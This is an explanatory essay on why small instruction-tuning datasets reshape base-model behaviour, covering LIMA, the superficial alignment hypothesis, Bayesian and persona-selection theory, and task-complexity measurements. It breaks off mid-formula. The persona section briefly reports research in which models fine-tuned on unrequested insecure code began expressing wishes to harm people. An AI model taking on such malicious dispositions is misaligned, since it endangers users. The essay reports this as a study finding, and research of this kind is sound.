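# Why a small amount of late training can change how a language model behaves: instruction tuning and chat style

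## Base models, instruction tuning and the size of the two training sets

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT by training these models in two stages. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, the network learns to predict the next token of general text such as web pages, books, code and encyclopaedia articles. The result is called a base model. Post-training covers all the training after that. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model on pairs of requests and good responses. Fine-tuning is the broader term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Later steps often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is adjusted according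 to the score each answer receives.

Instruction tuning can use as few as a thousand examples and still change almost everything a model writes. Most of the change a reader notices is in style (tone, format, length and how the model addresses the reader), not in the knowledge or skill behind an answer.

### What a base model does with a request

A base model continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a request. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations, a line on plant breeders' rights and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, also named Bush, but it added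 only the dates of his two terms and stopped after two sentences.

Often the base model doesn't answer at all. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, produced three more requests for stories, each about a different child or young man. InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI made from GPT-3, began telling the frog's story. When asked the purpose of a list in a piece of code, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the difference, and they report that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. InstructGPT and Tülu 3 had also been through reinforcement learning,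 so the contrast shows the effect of post-training as a whole, not of instruction tuning alone.

These continuations are sensible guesses about how a document would go on. A lone request for a story looks like an item in a list of writing exercises, and a question about code looks like part of an exam paper. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3 as "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage" in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), a base model often repeats the question, invents further questions, adds background, or answers in a rambling or unhelpful way. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that treats "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" as a pattern and may continue by asking for a cake recipe.

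### Next-token training, bits and KL divergence

Pretraining repeats one procedure many times. The network processes a text up to some point and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The program then adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

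The loss is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. An event of probability *p* carries log2(1/*p*) bits of information, so a token with probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit and a token with probability 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits.

These are example probabilities for the first token after the tiramisu request, before and after tuning. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

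| First token after the request | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Give" (another request) | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| "Posted" (a web page's date line) | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| "Tiramisu" (start of an answer) | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| "Here" (start of an answer) | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| All other tokens together | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Each column is a distribution over one token. A model's output distribution extends this to whole continuations. The probability of a full response is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end.

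KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions lie. Imagine a code for transmitting text that gives short codewords to likely tokens and long ones to unlikely tokens, log2(1/*p*) bits each. Text from the tuned model, sent with a code built for the tuned model, costs 1.875 bits on average for this first token. Sent with a code built for the base model, the same text costs 3.5625 bits, because "Tiramisu" and "Here" now need 4 bits apiece. The KL divergence is the difference, about 1.69 bits. As a formula, with *P* for the tuned model and *Q* for the base model, it is the sum over all tokens of *P* × log2(*P*/*Q*). (Swapping *P* and *Q* usually changes the result, though in this toy case it happens not to. The split among the "other" tokens is assumed to stay as it was.)

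A model that starts an answer one time in eight differs by fewer than two bits from one that does so three times in four, yet the two would seem like different systems to someone typing in requests.

### The instruction-tuning loss, the chat template and adapters

Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining rule and changes what the rule applies to. As Lambert describes standard practice, the loss function stays the same, the learning rate (the size of each nudge) drops by a factor of ten to a hundred, and the program ignores the tokens of the request when it adds up the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) has the formula:

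loss = −Σ *w* × log *p*(token | everything before it), with *w* = 1 for tokens of the response and *w* = 0 for all others.

The network still uses the request to predict the response, but it isn't rewarded for predicting what users will ask. Hewitt and colleagues write this objective as minimizing the average of −log *p*(response | instruction) over the dataset. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats this response-only loss as the conventional choice and compares it with a variant that also gives some weight to the request's tokens.

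The program and the network both rely on a chat template, a fixed set of markers around the turns of a conversation, to separate the request from the response. In the template that Hewitt and colleagues use, a text consists of a start marker, a label for the user's turn, the request, a label for the assistant's turn, the response and an end marker. When a person types a question into the finished assistant, software wraps it in the same markers, adds the label for the assistant's turn, and lets the network continue until it produces the end marker. The assistant is still predicting the next token, and in its tuning data a helpful answer and an end marker always followed that label.

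Developers can do this without altering the original weights. They freeze those weights and train an adapter, a small set of added numbers that changes what the network computes. In the most common design, each large grid of weights gets a correction made by multiplying two thin strips of numbers. For a square grid 8,192 weights on a side, about 67 million in all, two strips of width 8 hold 131,072 trainable numbers, or one for every 512 original weights. Anything the model learns through the adapter has to fit in those added numbers, so adapters are useful for studying how large a change in behaviour is.

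### Two million to one

The best-known small dataset is described in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 requests paired with responses to make an assistant, also called LIMA. They took 750 pairs from community sites (Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction), wrote 200 themselves and drew the remaining 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The requests vary widely, but the responses are all in the style of a helpful AI assistant. The set contains roughly 750,000 tokens. Responses make up about nine tenths of it, based on the average lengths listed in the paper, and 200 wikiHow articles supply more than half of the response text.

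LIMA's base model was the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) pretrained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. That is nearly 1.9 million pretraining tokens for each token of tuning data. Each update to LLaMA's weights during pretraining used a batch of 4 million tokens, so all of LIMA's tuning data would have filled less than a fifth of one batch.

This is surprising because a thousand examples would barely matter if a model's behaviour simply reflected how often it had seen each pattern in its training text. If the pretraining text contained a million bare requests, one eighth of them followed by an answer, adding LIMA's thousand answered requests would raise the share of answered requests from 12.5 per cent to just under 12.6. The model's behaviour would not noticeably change, and it would still continue the frog prompt with more prompts.

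The ratio between the sizes of the two datasets overstates the imbalance in one respect. Dividing each dataset's size by its batch size gives the number of times that training run adjusted the weights, and these two numbers are much closer together.

| | LLaMA 65B, pretraining | LIMA, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the dataset | about 1.4 trillion | about 750,000 |
| Passes over the data | about one for most sources | 5 to 10 |
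| Adjustments of the weights | about 350,000 | about 160 to 310 |
| Learning rate | 0.00015 at its peak, a tenth of that at the end | 0.00001 at the start, then falling |

Pretraining made between about 1,000 and a little over 2,000 times as many adjustments to the model as the tuning did. That ratio is far below two million to one, but it is still large. The tuning run also took smaller steps, with a learning rate that started below the level at which LLaMA's pretraining had finished.

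The token count also leaves out what the pretraining text contained. Stack Exchange made up 2 per cent of LLaMA's training mixture, or about 28 billion tokens, and Touvron and colleagues had sorted the answers under each question by score, best first. The base model had therefore been trained on many examples of a question followed directly by a highly rated answer before it was fine-tuned on LIMA's 400 Stack Exchange examples. Hewitt and colleagues warn that developers of more recent base models increasingly mix instruction data into pretraining, so a "base" model may already have had some training as an assistant. LLaMA is a cleaner case than most because the bulk of its web text dates from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and so can't include answers copied from it.

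LIMA is an extreme example of a general imbalance. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for the instruction-tuning step of InstructGPT. That step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If tuning can achieve a lot with so little data and compute, the model must have learned most of what it needs in pretraining. OpenAI drew this inference when it released InstructGPT. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the process as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI reasoned that tuning used less than 2 per cent of pretraining's compute and data, so it had only a limited ability to teach new capabilities.

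Zhou and colleagues stated this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis a year later. They proposed that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means post-training of the kind described above. A subdistribution is a portion of all the text the base model could already write, which includes exam papers, forum threads, lists and encyclopaedia entries. The portion used for alignment is the text that reads like a helpful reply. As a corollary, if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, a rather small set of examples should be enough. They tested this with LIMA, which did well enough against the commercial assistants of its day to make the hypothesis famous.

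The claim is loosely worded. It gives no figure for "almost entirely" and no way to tell a format from a capability in doubtful cases, such as the habit of working through a problem step by step before answering. Later researchers have proposed a formal version that measures how much more information a task needs once the base model is given. Lambert thinks the claim is wrong as an account of post-training today. He grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, and that small, focused datasets work well for chat. But he objects that these gains do not always carry over to harder skills, and that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a choice of format. He now puts the useful scale for instruction tuning at around a million prompts. His objection weakens the first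 half of the hypothesis, about capabilities, much more than the narrower claim that a model can pick up an assistant's style from very little data, which he largely concedes.

Even the narrow claim raises three questions. The first is why a thousand examples are enough when, judging by quantity alone, they should have almost no effect after the trillion tokens before them. The second is why the assistant's manner appears in response to all kinds of requests, when LIMA's examples cover only a tiny fraction of what people ask. The third is whether the new style can be trained away as easily as it was added, as might be expected of a change that came from so little data. Researchers disagree about whether it can.

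## Theory: why a little evidence can select a kind of text

Text comes from many kinds of source, and a series of examples in the same style is evidence about which kind of source is writing. A few such examples can make a source probable even if it was very unlikely at first. If the examples were evidence only about how text in general continues, a thousand answered requests would have little effect alongside a million unanswered ones.

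### The base model as a mixture of sources

Suppose that a base model's predictions after a request are a weighted average over kinds of source: exam papers, lists of writing exercises, forum threads, spam, and a helpful person who answers. Write *p*ᵢ(*y*) for the probability that source *i* continues the request with the text *y*. Write *w*ᵢ for the share of source *i*, meaning the probability, given the request, that this source is the one writing. The shares add up to 1, and the base model's distribution over whole responses is

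*q*(*y*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*y*) + … = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*y*).

Call the helpful answerer component *k*, and suppose that tuning moves the model from *q* to *p*ₖ, so that it always writes as the helpful answerer. The size of that change in bits has a limit, which takes one line of algebra to find. No term in the sum is negative, so the whole is at least as large as its *k*-th term: *q*(*y*) ≥ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ(*y*). It follows that *p*ₖ(*y*)/*q*(*y*) ≤ 1/*w*ₖ for every response the answerer might write. The KL divergence is the average of log2(*p*ₖ/*q*) over those responses, and an average can't exceed the largest possible value, so

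KL(*p*ₖ ‖ *q*) ≤ log2(1/*w*ₖ).

If the helpful answerer has a share of one in a million, the limit is log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. This limit applies to the whole response, however long it is, because the derivation doesn't depend on length. By comparison, a change of one bit per token would total 400 bits over a 400-token answer.

A divergence of 20 bits can still replace nearly everything the model writes. Total variation distance measures this: it is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. If no other source ever writes what the helpful answerer writes, the set of the answerer's responses has probability *w*ₖ before tuning and 1 afterwards. The gap is 1 − *w*ₖ, which here is 0.999999, and the inequality above rules out anything larger.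 One response in a million was a helpful answer before tuning, and every response is one afterwards. (The limit holds in one direction only. KL(*q* ‖ *p*ₖ) can be infinite, because the base model writes things that the answerer never would.)

### How ten responses overcome odds of a million to one

Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence needed to make the switch. After a response, the odds that the text comes from the helpful answerer equal the previous odds multiplied by how many times more probable the response is from the answerer than from the other sources. If each training response is 32 times more probable from the answerer, it contributes 5 bits of evidence, since 32 is 2⁵, and the bits from successive responses add up.

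| Training responses | Evidence | Odds on the helpful answerer | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 10 bits | 1 to 977 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 15 bits | 1 to 31 | 3% |
| 4 | 20 bits | about even | 51% |
| 5 | 25 bits | 34 to 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 50 bits | about 2³⁰ (a billion) to 1 | all but a billionth |

The figure of 5 bits is invented, but it is modest. LIMA's responses average roughly 675 tokens, and 5 bits spread over that many tokens means that the answerer gives each token a probability only about half a per cent higher than the other sources do.

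This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining set. Ten times as much text with the same mix of sources would leave the answerer's share unchanged. A smaller share would require more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. If helpful answerers were a thousand times rarer, the model would need 10 more bits, which is two more responses.

This argument assumes that the training responses all come from one source. If each document had its own source, drawn independently from the same mix, a thousand new documents would reveal little about the source of the next one, and the vote count would be the right calculation. Two features of instruction tuning support the single-source assumption. First, the label for the assistant's turn appears before every response but before very little of the pretraining text. Second, the training program computes its loss on the tuning data alone,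 so the pretraining documents no longer pull the model back towards the old mix.

### New topics, and a prediction about long responses

The mixture also explains why an assistant's manner appears on requests unlike those in its training set. Component *k* is a source of text that already has ways of writing about every topic. Tuning on examples about cooking and physics raises that component's share of the mixture, so its way of answering a question about tax law also becomes more likely, without separate training on tax law.

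The size of this effect depends on which other sources of text the examples rule out. Responses that are all recipes fit a helpful answerer and a recipe website about equally well, so both keep substantial probability. A physics question then makes the helpful answerer more likely, because recipe websites seldom contain physics questions. On this account, even narrow training data can produce a general assistant, provided the new request would be unlikely to appear in the narrow source.

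The theory predicts that the base model and the tuned model differ mostly early in a response, which researchers can test. The divergence over a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token, given the text so far. If the total can't exceed 20 bits, a 400-token response averages at most a twentieth of a bit per token, and the limit is lower for longer responses. The opening of a helpful answer raises the answerer's share in the base model's predictions. If each token adds 2 bits of evidence for the answerer, ten tokens bring the share from one in a million to about a half, and twenty bring the odds to about a million to one in favour. From then on, the two models make nearly the same next-token predictions.

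Under this limit, a brief, large difference can still appear late in a response, such as a closing offer of further help that only an assistant would write, but a steady difference can't continue at every token however long the response runs. The word-by-word comparisons described later show which of these happens.

### From in-context learning to the persona selection model

The mathematics comes from work on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt without any further training. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that this ability is a by-product of predicting coherent documents. Each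 document has a hidden concept, such as the pattern of a short biography, which goes from name to nationality to occupation. A model has to infer the concept to predict the rest of the document, and it can infer the concept shared by a list of examples in the same way.

They model pretraining text as a mixture like the one above, in which each component is a hidden Markov model (a simple random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step). They prove that as the number of examples *n* grows, every wrong concept's share relative to the right one's shrinks as exp(*n* × *r*), where *r* is a negative average log-likelihood ratio. In the table above, each response likewise cuts the rivals' share relative to the answerer's by a factor of 32.

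The proof requires that the right concept already be in the mixture and that it differ enough from every rival. The KL divergence between them, summed over the tokens of one example, must exceed an error term that arises because a list of unrelated examples doesn't look like a natural document. The theory also assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic text generated from such a mixture. The networks learned in context, and the hidden concepts were crucial to that ability. But larger networks did better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which a theory about the pretraining distribution alone doesn't explain.

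*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a later analysis that reached a similar limit using a different method. For a mixture of *N* components and a context of length τ, the error is at most log(*N*)/τ. If the components are *N* equally common sources, log(1/*w*) equals log(*N*), and dividing this fixed total by τ gives the average per token.

These results concern examples in a prompt, which do not change the network's weights. Essayists extended the idea from prompts to training. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators that can produce many characters without being any one of them. A lecture published with the RLHF Book traces the next step to Scott Alexander's essay *Janus' Simulators* (January 2023). Alexander argued that penalising a simulator for producing bad characters leaves it simulating only one, the helpful, honest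 and harmless assistant.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, gives the fullest statement of the theory. It uses "persona" for any character a model has learned to simulate, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In this account, pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, which contains competing hypotheses about whether the character labelled "Assistant" is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training pair makes the hypotheses that predicted the response more likely and those that predicted something else less likely. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a particular conversation can narrow it further.

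The model's behaviour before tuning and outside the chat template gives this account some support. Marks and colleagues point out that developers could already make a rudimentary assistant from a base model by placing example conversations in its prompt, fourteen of them in one case from 2021. This gives the model new evidence without changing its weights. Conversely, a finished assistant given text without the template often continues it much as a base model would. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the template, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook's file and wrote the file's metadata, so post-training had not removed this other way of continuing text.

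The same paper applies the idea to cases where training on one habit changes others. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. A model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests began to produce text expressing a wish to harm people. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, essentially the same responses did not have that broad effect. The mixture explains the difference, because insecure code that nobody asked for is more probable from a malicious programmer than from a helpful one. When the user asks for it, both would write it, so the response is almost no evidence about which of them is writing.

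Explanations like these are easy to construct after the fact. A commenter on *the persona selection model* argued that the theory would have fitted the opposite result equally well, because most insecure code is written by well-meaning amateurs and a model trained on it should therefore have stayed benign. One of the paper's authors replied that the training examples look deliberate. He estimated that about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that opens a file to every user. The commenter disputed this but conceded that the bird names were harder to dismiss. The objection is fair because nobody has an independent list of the sources and their shares, so a defender can adjust both to fit a result. It applies less to the prediction about long responses, since a limit that doesn't grow with length holds for any choice of shares.

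### Where training departs from Bayes' rule

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, differs from Bayesian updating and can be much slower, as a toy network shows. Its only adjustable numbers are scores *z*ᵢ, and each share *w*ᵢ is proportional to *e* raised to the power *z*ᵢ. For one response with 5 bits of evidence, Bayes' rule raises the answerer's score by about 3.5 relative to the others. Gradient descent on the usual loss raises it by the learning rate times the difference between the answerer's share after the response and its share before. At the start those shares are 32 in a million and 1 in a million, so with a learning rate of 1 the score rises by about 0.00003. At that rate the network would need more than ten thousand steps to favour the answerer, whereas LIMA's tuning took 160 to 310.

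A real network has billions of adjustable numbers, and common optimisers rescale small gradients, so the toy case doesn't predict how long real tuning takes. It does show that speed depends on the training procedure as well as the evidence. The counts of four and ten responses therefore illustrate how evidence accumulates and aren't recommended amounts of training data. The limit on divergence still holds, because it compares two distributions regardless of how training got from one to the other.

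Fine-tuning also departs from Bayes' rule by repeating examples, which the rule counts only once. LIMA's training passed over its data five to ten times. Another commenter on *the persona selection model* thinks fine-tuning can approximate Bayesian reasoning with the right settings, but that the usual settings give each new document more influence than a pretraining document had. The same commenter suggests estimating how many bits of evidence it would take to bring a model to a given hypothesis. A participant in the discussion *What is a good mathematical framing for 'personas'?* says it is strongly suspected but not yet proven that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning in general.

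Even in-context learning, where the theory began, may not be Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose such a learner predicts the next item, draws an item from that prediction, adds it to the data and predicts again. Averaged over the possible draws, the new prediction should equal the old one, because a learner can't gain evidence from its own guesses. A model that fails this test isn't doing exact Bayesian inference, though it might still shift towards the right source as examples accumulate. *AutoElicit* also cites work that finds in-context learning consistent with the Bayesian account.

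Marks and colleagues call the strict version of their idea, in which fine-tuning only updates the shares, "somewhat too strong". They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a question about dice and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They had the model continue the user's text from the moment the coin landed, and it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about even chances. If post-training had only selected who speaks in the assistant's turn, the chances in the user's turn should have stayed about even. One explanation they offer is that the assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. Their account also allows for new learning, since post-training had to teach Anthropic's syntax for operating software tools,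 which no persona in the pretraining text knew.

### A character that pretraining barely contained

Selection can't produce text that no component writes, and some observers doubt that the assistant was among the components to begin with. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) holds that the assistant began as a badly underspecified character, and in the discussion of the essay describes developers as "creating a guy from scratch", whether they like it or not. On this view, most and perhaps all of the assistant's noticeable traits either came from people's direct choices early on, perhaps made without much thought, or arose as the models filled in details that nobody had specified. *llms roleplay characters* gives a similar account, in which companies asked for something cheerful, friendly, helpful and unwilling to embarrass them, and left the base model to work out what kind of person behaves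 that way.

The mixture can express this view as an extra cost. Let *t* be the distribution of the tuned model, which need not match any component, and let *p*ₖ be a component close to it. The same algebra as before gives

KL(*t* ‖ *q*) ≤ log2(1/*w*ₖ) + KL(*t* ‖ *p*ₖ).

The first term is the number of bits needed to select the nearest existing source, and it doesn't grow with length. The second term covers whatever is new about the tuned model, and it can grow with every token. At a tenth of a bit per token, it would add 40 bits over a 400-token response, twice the first term. So if *the void* is right about style, and the assistant's phrasing is new throughout, the difference from the base model could persist through a response instead of fading.

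A little evidence can still select a new character, though. If a base model has learned to combine traits freely, it gives some probability to combinations that no author ever wrote. With twenty independent yes-or-no traits, each at even odds, any one combination has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, which is the share assumed so far for the helpful answerer. Selecting that combination takes 20 bits of evidence, even if the pretraining text never contained such a person. Much of what nostalgebraist describes, with some traits chosen by people and others filled in by the model, fits this account well. It fits less well where the traits depend on one another, because choosing some of them then makes others more likely.

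An experiment with an invented character suggests that a detailed character takes more evidence to select. *alignment fine tuning is character writing* reports that a short description wasn't enough for a model to play the character well. With the full text of a story about her in the prompt, the model could respond as she would, even in situations far from the plot. The author writes that a vague description produces a crude stereotype. In the mixture view, it takes few bits of evidence to pick out a common type and many to pick out a particular person, but in both cases the manner carries over to new situations once the model has identified who is speaking.

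The evidence on skills is more mixed. Marks and colleagues cite two experiments from 2025. In one, by Guo and others, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, as selection would predict. In the other, by Donoway and others, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appeared to learn to solve them from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that more post-training will give models more room to learn things that pretraining didn't supply. Newer pretraining collections also include descriptions of earlier chatbots, so a character that was hard to find in the text of 2020 is likely to have a larger share in a base model trained today.

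## Measurements of how much information a change in behaviour needs

The figure of 20 bits in the mixture argument rested on an assumed share for the helpful answerer. Several groups have instead looked for the smallest change that gives a model a new ability and counted the bits needed to write that change down. Their tests cover school mathematics, translation, logic puzzles and format rules such as writing without commas. None of these studies measures the assistant's style itself, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

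### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the superficial alignment hypothesis measurable by restating it in terms of the length of a program. Suppose a programmer already has a base model's weights and wants a computer to solve 90 per cent of a set of school maths problems. She writes a program that can call on the model. The length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target is the complexity of the task, given the model:

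C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) such that program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on task T.

Here θ is the model's weights and δ is the target score. A task consists of the possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring each answer. A program's score is the average score of its answers over the inputs. C(T_δ) is the same quantity for a programmer who has no model. The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task.

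In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest would need a very long program from scratch but only a short one with a pretrained model. The definition doesn't fix what counts as a short program or a high score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cut-off, so they plot the best score they can reach at each length. They also can't measure C(T_δ), because that would mean finding the shortest program that solves maths problems without any pretrained model. The claim that this program would be long is therefore an assumption, though a fairly safe one.

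### Three ways to build a short program

No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so researchers can only write programs and test them. If a program of *b* bits reaches the target, the complexity is at most *b*, but an undiscovered shorter program may also reach it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs in three ways, each of which tends to overestimate the complexity for a different reason.

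One kind of program contains compressed training examples. It decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The compression uses a code built from the model's predictions, so text that the model already predicts well takes up little space. The program's size overestimates the information needed to change the behaviour, because the program contains everything in the examples, including names and phrasing irrelevant to the task.

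Another kind contains a trained adapter and no examples. The researchers can train the adapter on the whole dataset, since only the stored numbers count towards the length. Each number normally takes 16 bits, whether or not the task needs that much precision. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA uses fewer bits by learning how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them.

The remaining programs leave the weights unchanged and put a compressed prompt in front of each question. The prompt holds a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task. Memory limits its size, and the search covers only wordings that someone tried.

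Counting changed weights can give a very loose upper bound on the information a change in behaviour needs. BitDelta, an earlier method by Liu and others, stores the difference between a base model and its tuned version at about one bit per weight. SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights, so its difference would take about 3 billion bits. The whole maths dataset that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used takes about 30 million bits. Anyone with that dataset and the training script can reproduce the tuned model, so counting changed weights overstates the information about a hundredfold.

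The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the information LIMA gained from fine-tuning, which is the nearest thing to a measurement of style. Fine-tuning changed all 65 billion of its weights, which occupy about a trillion bits at 16 bits each, but the examples and a short script determine the result. If the base model compressed LIMA's 750,000 tokens to 2.5 bits each (an assumed figure), the dataset would take about 1.9 million bits, or 234 kilobytes. That covers everything LIMA learned from its examples, including whatever it retained about the subjects of 200 wikiHow articles. The style alone must need less, but how much less can't be determined from this limit.

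### What programs of a few kilobits can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo3, a model family whose developers have released its training data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 1.2 million bits, or 150 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

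Code probably makes up much of those shortest programs. The lengths include the Python script but not the libraries it loads. The script that only runs the unaltered model takes 2,952 bits, and the scripts for the prompt methods take 3,704. If the two record programs use prompts, as most of the shortest ones do, their compressed prompts take up only about 650 and 290 bits, roughly the size of one or two worked examples. The choice of programming language also shifts all lengths by a constant, which matters a good deal for a program of half a kilobyte, though little for one of a megabyte.

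Prompts work best at the shortest permitted lengths, small sets of training examples at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried storing a few examples together with a few trained numbers that weight what the model learns from each, but saw no clear improvement. They can't tell whether this is because their bounds are already tight or because that particular combination was a poor idea.

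Task complexity measures how compactly a change can be written down as a program. It does not measure how much data a training procedure needs to find that program, so an adapter may be small even though it was trained on 395,000 maths examples. The critics have a point about the data needed when they observe that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more tuning data.

### Instruction following cost more than mathematics

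The third task was IFEval, which gives a model requests such as "Explain concept X" together with rules that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case. All the models needed slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores. In a separate comparison on the final pretraining checkpoints, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed 5 million bits for its best maths score and 25 million for its best IFEval score.

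IFEval, a test of formats, needed five times as much information as mathematics here, though it should need little if later training mainly teaches formats. Part of the reason may be that IFEval tests whether a model can obey many unrelated rules on demand, whereas an assistant's style is one manner that it can use every time. The training answers, which a larger Olmo3 model wrote, also contain a lot of text besides the rules. Both figures are upper bounds, so mathematics could actually need more information than IFEval.

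IFEval also doesn't measure whether the explanation of concept X is any good. The best program for a randomly initialised Olmo3, with no pretraining, scored 1.1 per cent on GSM8K but 26.6 per cent on IFEval, presumably because nonsense can satisfy a rule such as one against commas.

Pretraining raised the best attainable scores to 68.5 and 67.6 per cent, but the model needed long programs to reach them. The smaller SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only with a program of 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a whole new set of weights. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain in either model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training greatly reduces how much information is needed to reach the performance that pretraining made possible.

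The post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain why so little information remained to be added. The post-training runs were also large. Olmo3's used 45 billion tokens, 60,000 times as many as LIMA's, so the drop in complexity doesn't show what a thousand examples would have done.

### From intrinsic dimension to thirteen numbers

Researchers were asking how few numbers a fine-tuned model needs before there were chat assistants. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used this formula:

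θ = θ₀ + P(*v*).

Here θ₀ is the pretrained weights, *v* is a short list of *d* trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that turns *v* into a change to every weight in the network. Training adjusts only *v*. The researchers repeated the training with different values of *d*. The smallest *d* that reached 90 per cent of the score from ordinary fine-tuning is an estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension.

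RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, and 774 to judge whether two questions meant the same. The second task had about a hundred times as many training examples but needed less than four times as many numbers. The 90 per cent target is less demanding than it sounds. If full training reaches 85 per cent accuracy, the target is 76.5 per cent, and random guessing scores 50 per cent on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions.

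Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. It fell steadily for all six, although pretraining never used their data. Larger models also tended to need fewer numbers. They interpreted the dimension as a description length. On this interpretation, the 207 numbers are a description that fits in less than a kilobyte, and better pretraining shortens the description that a new task needs. The definition of task complexity uses the same idea but also covers prompts and examples.

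Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took the count much lower, and did it with a model that writes out its solutions. Even the thinnest standard adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each grid of weights W to

W′ = W + UΣ(*v*₁P₁ + *v*₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

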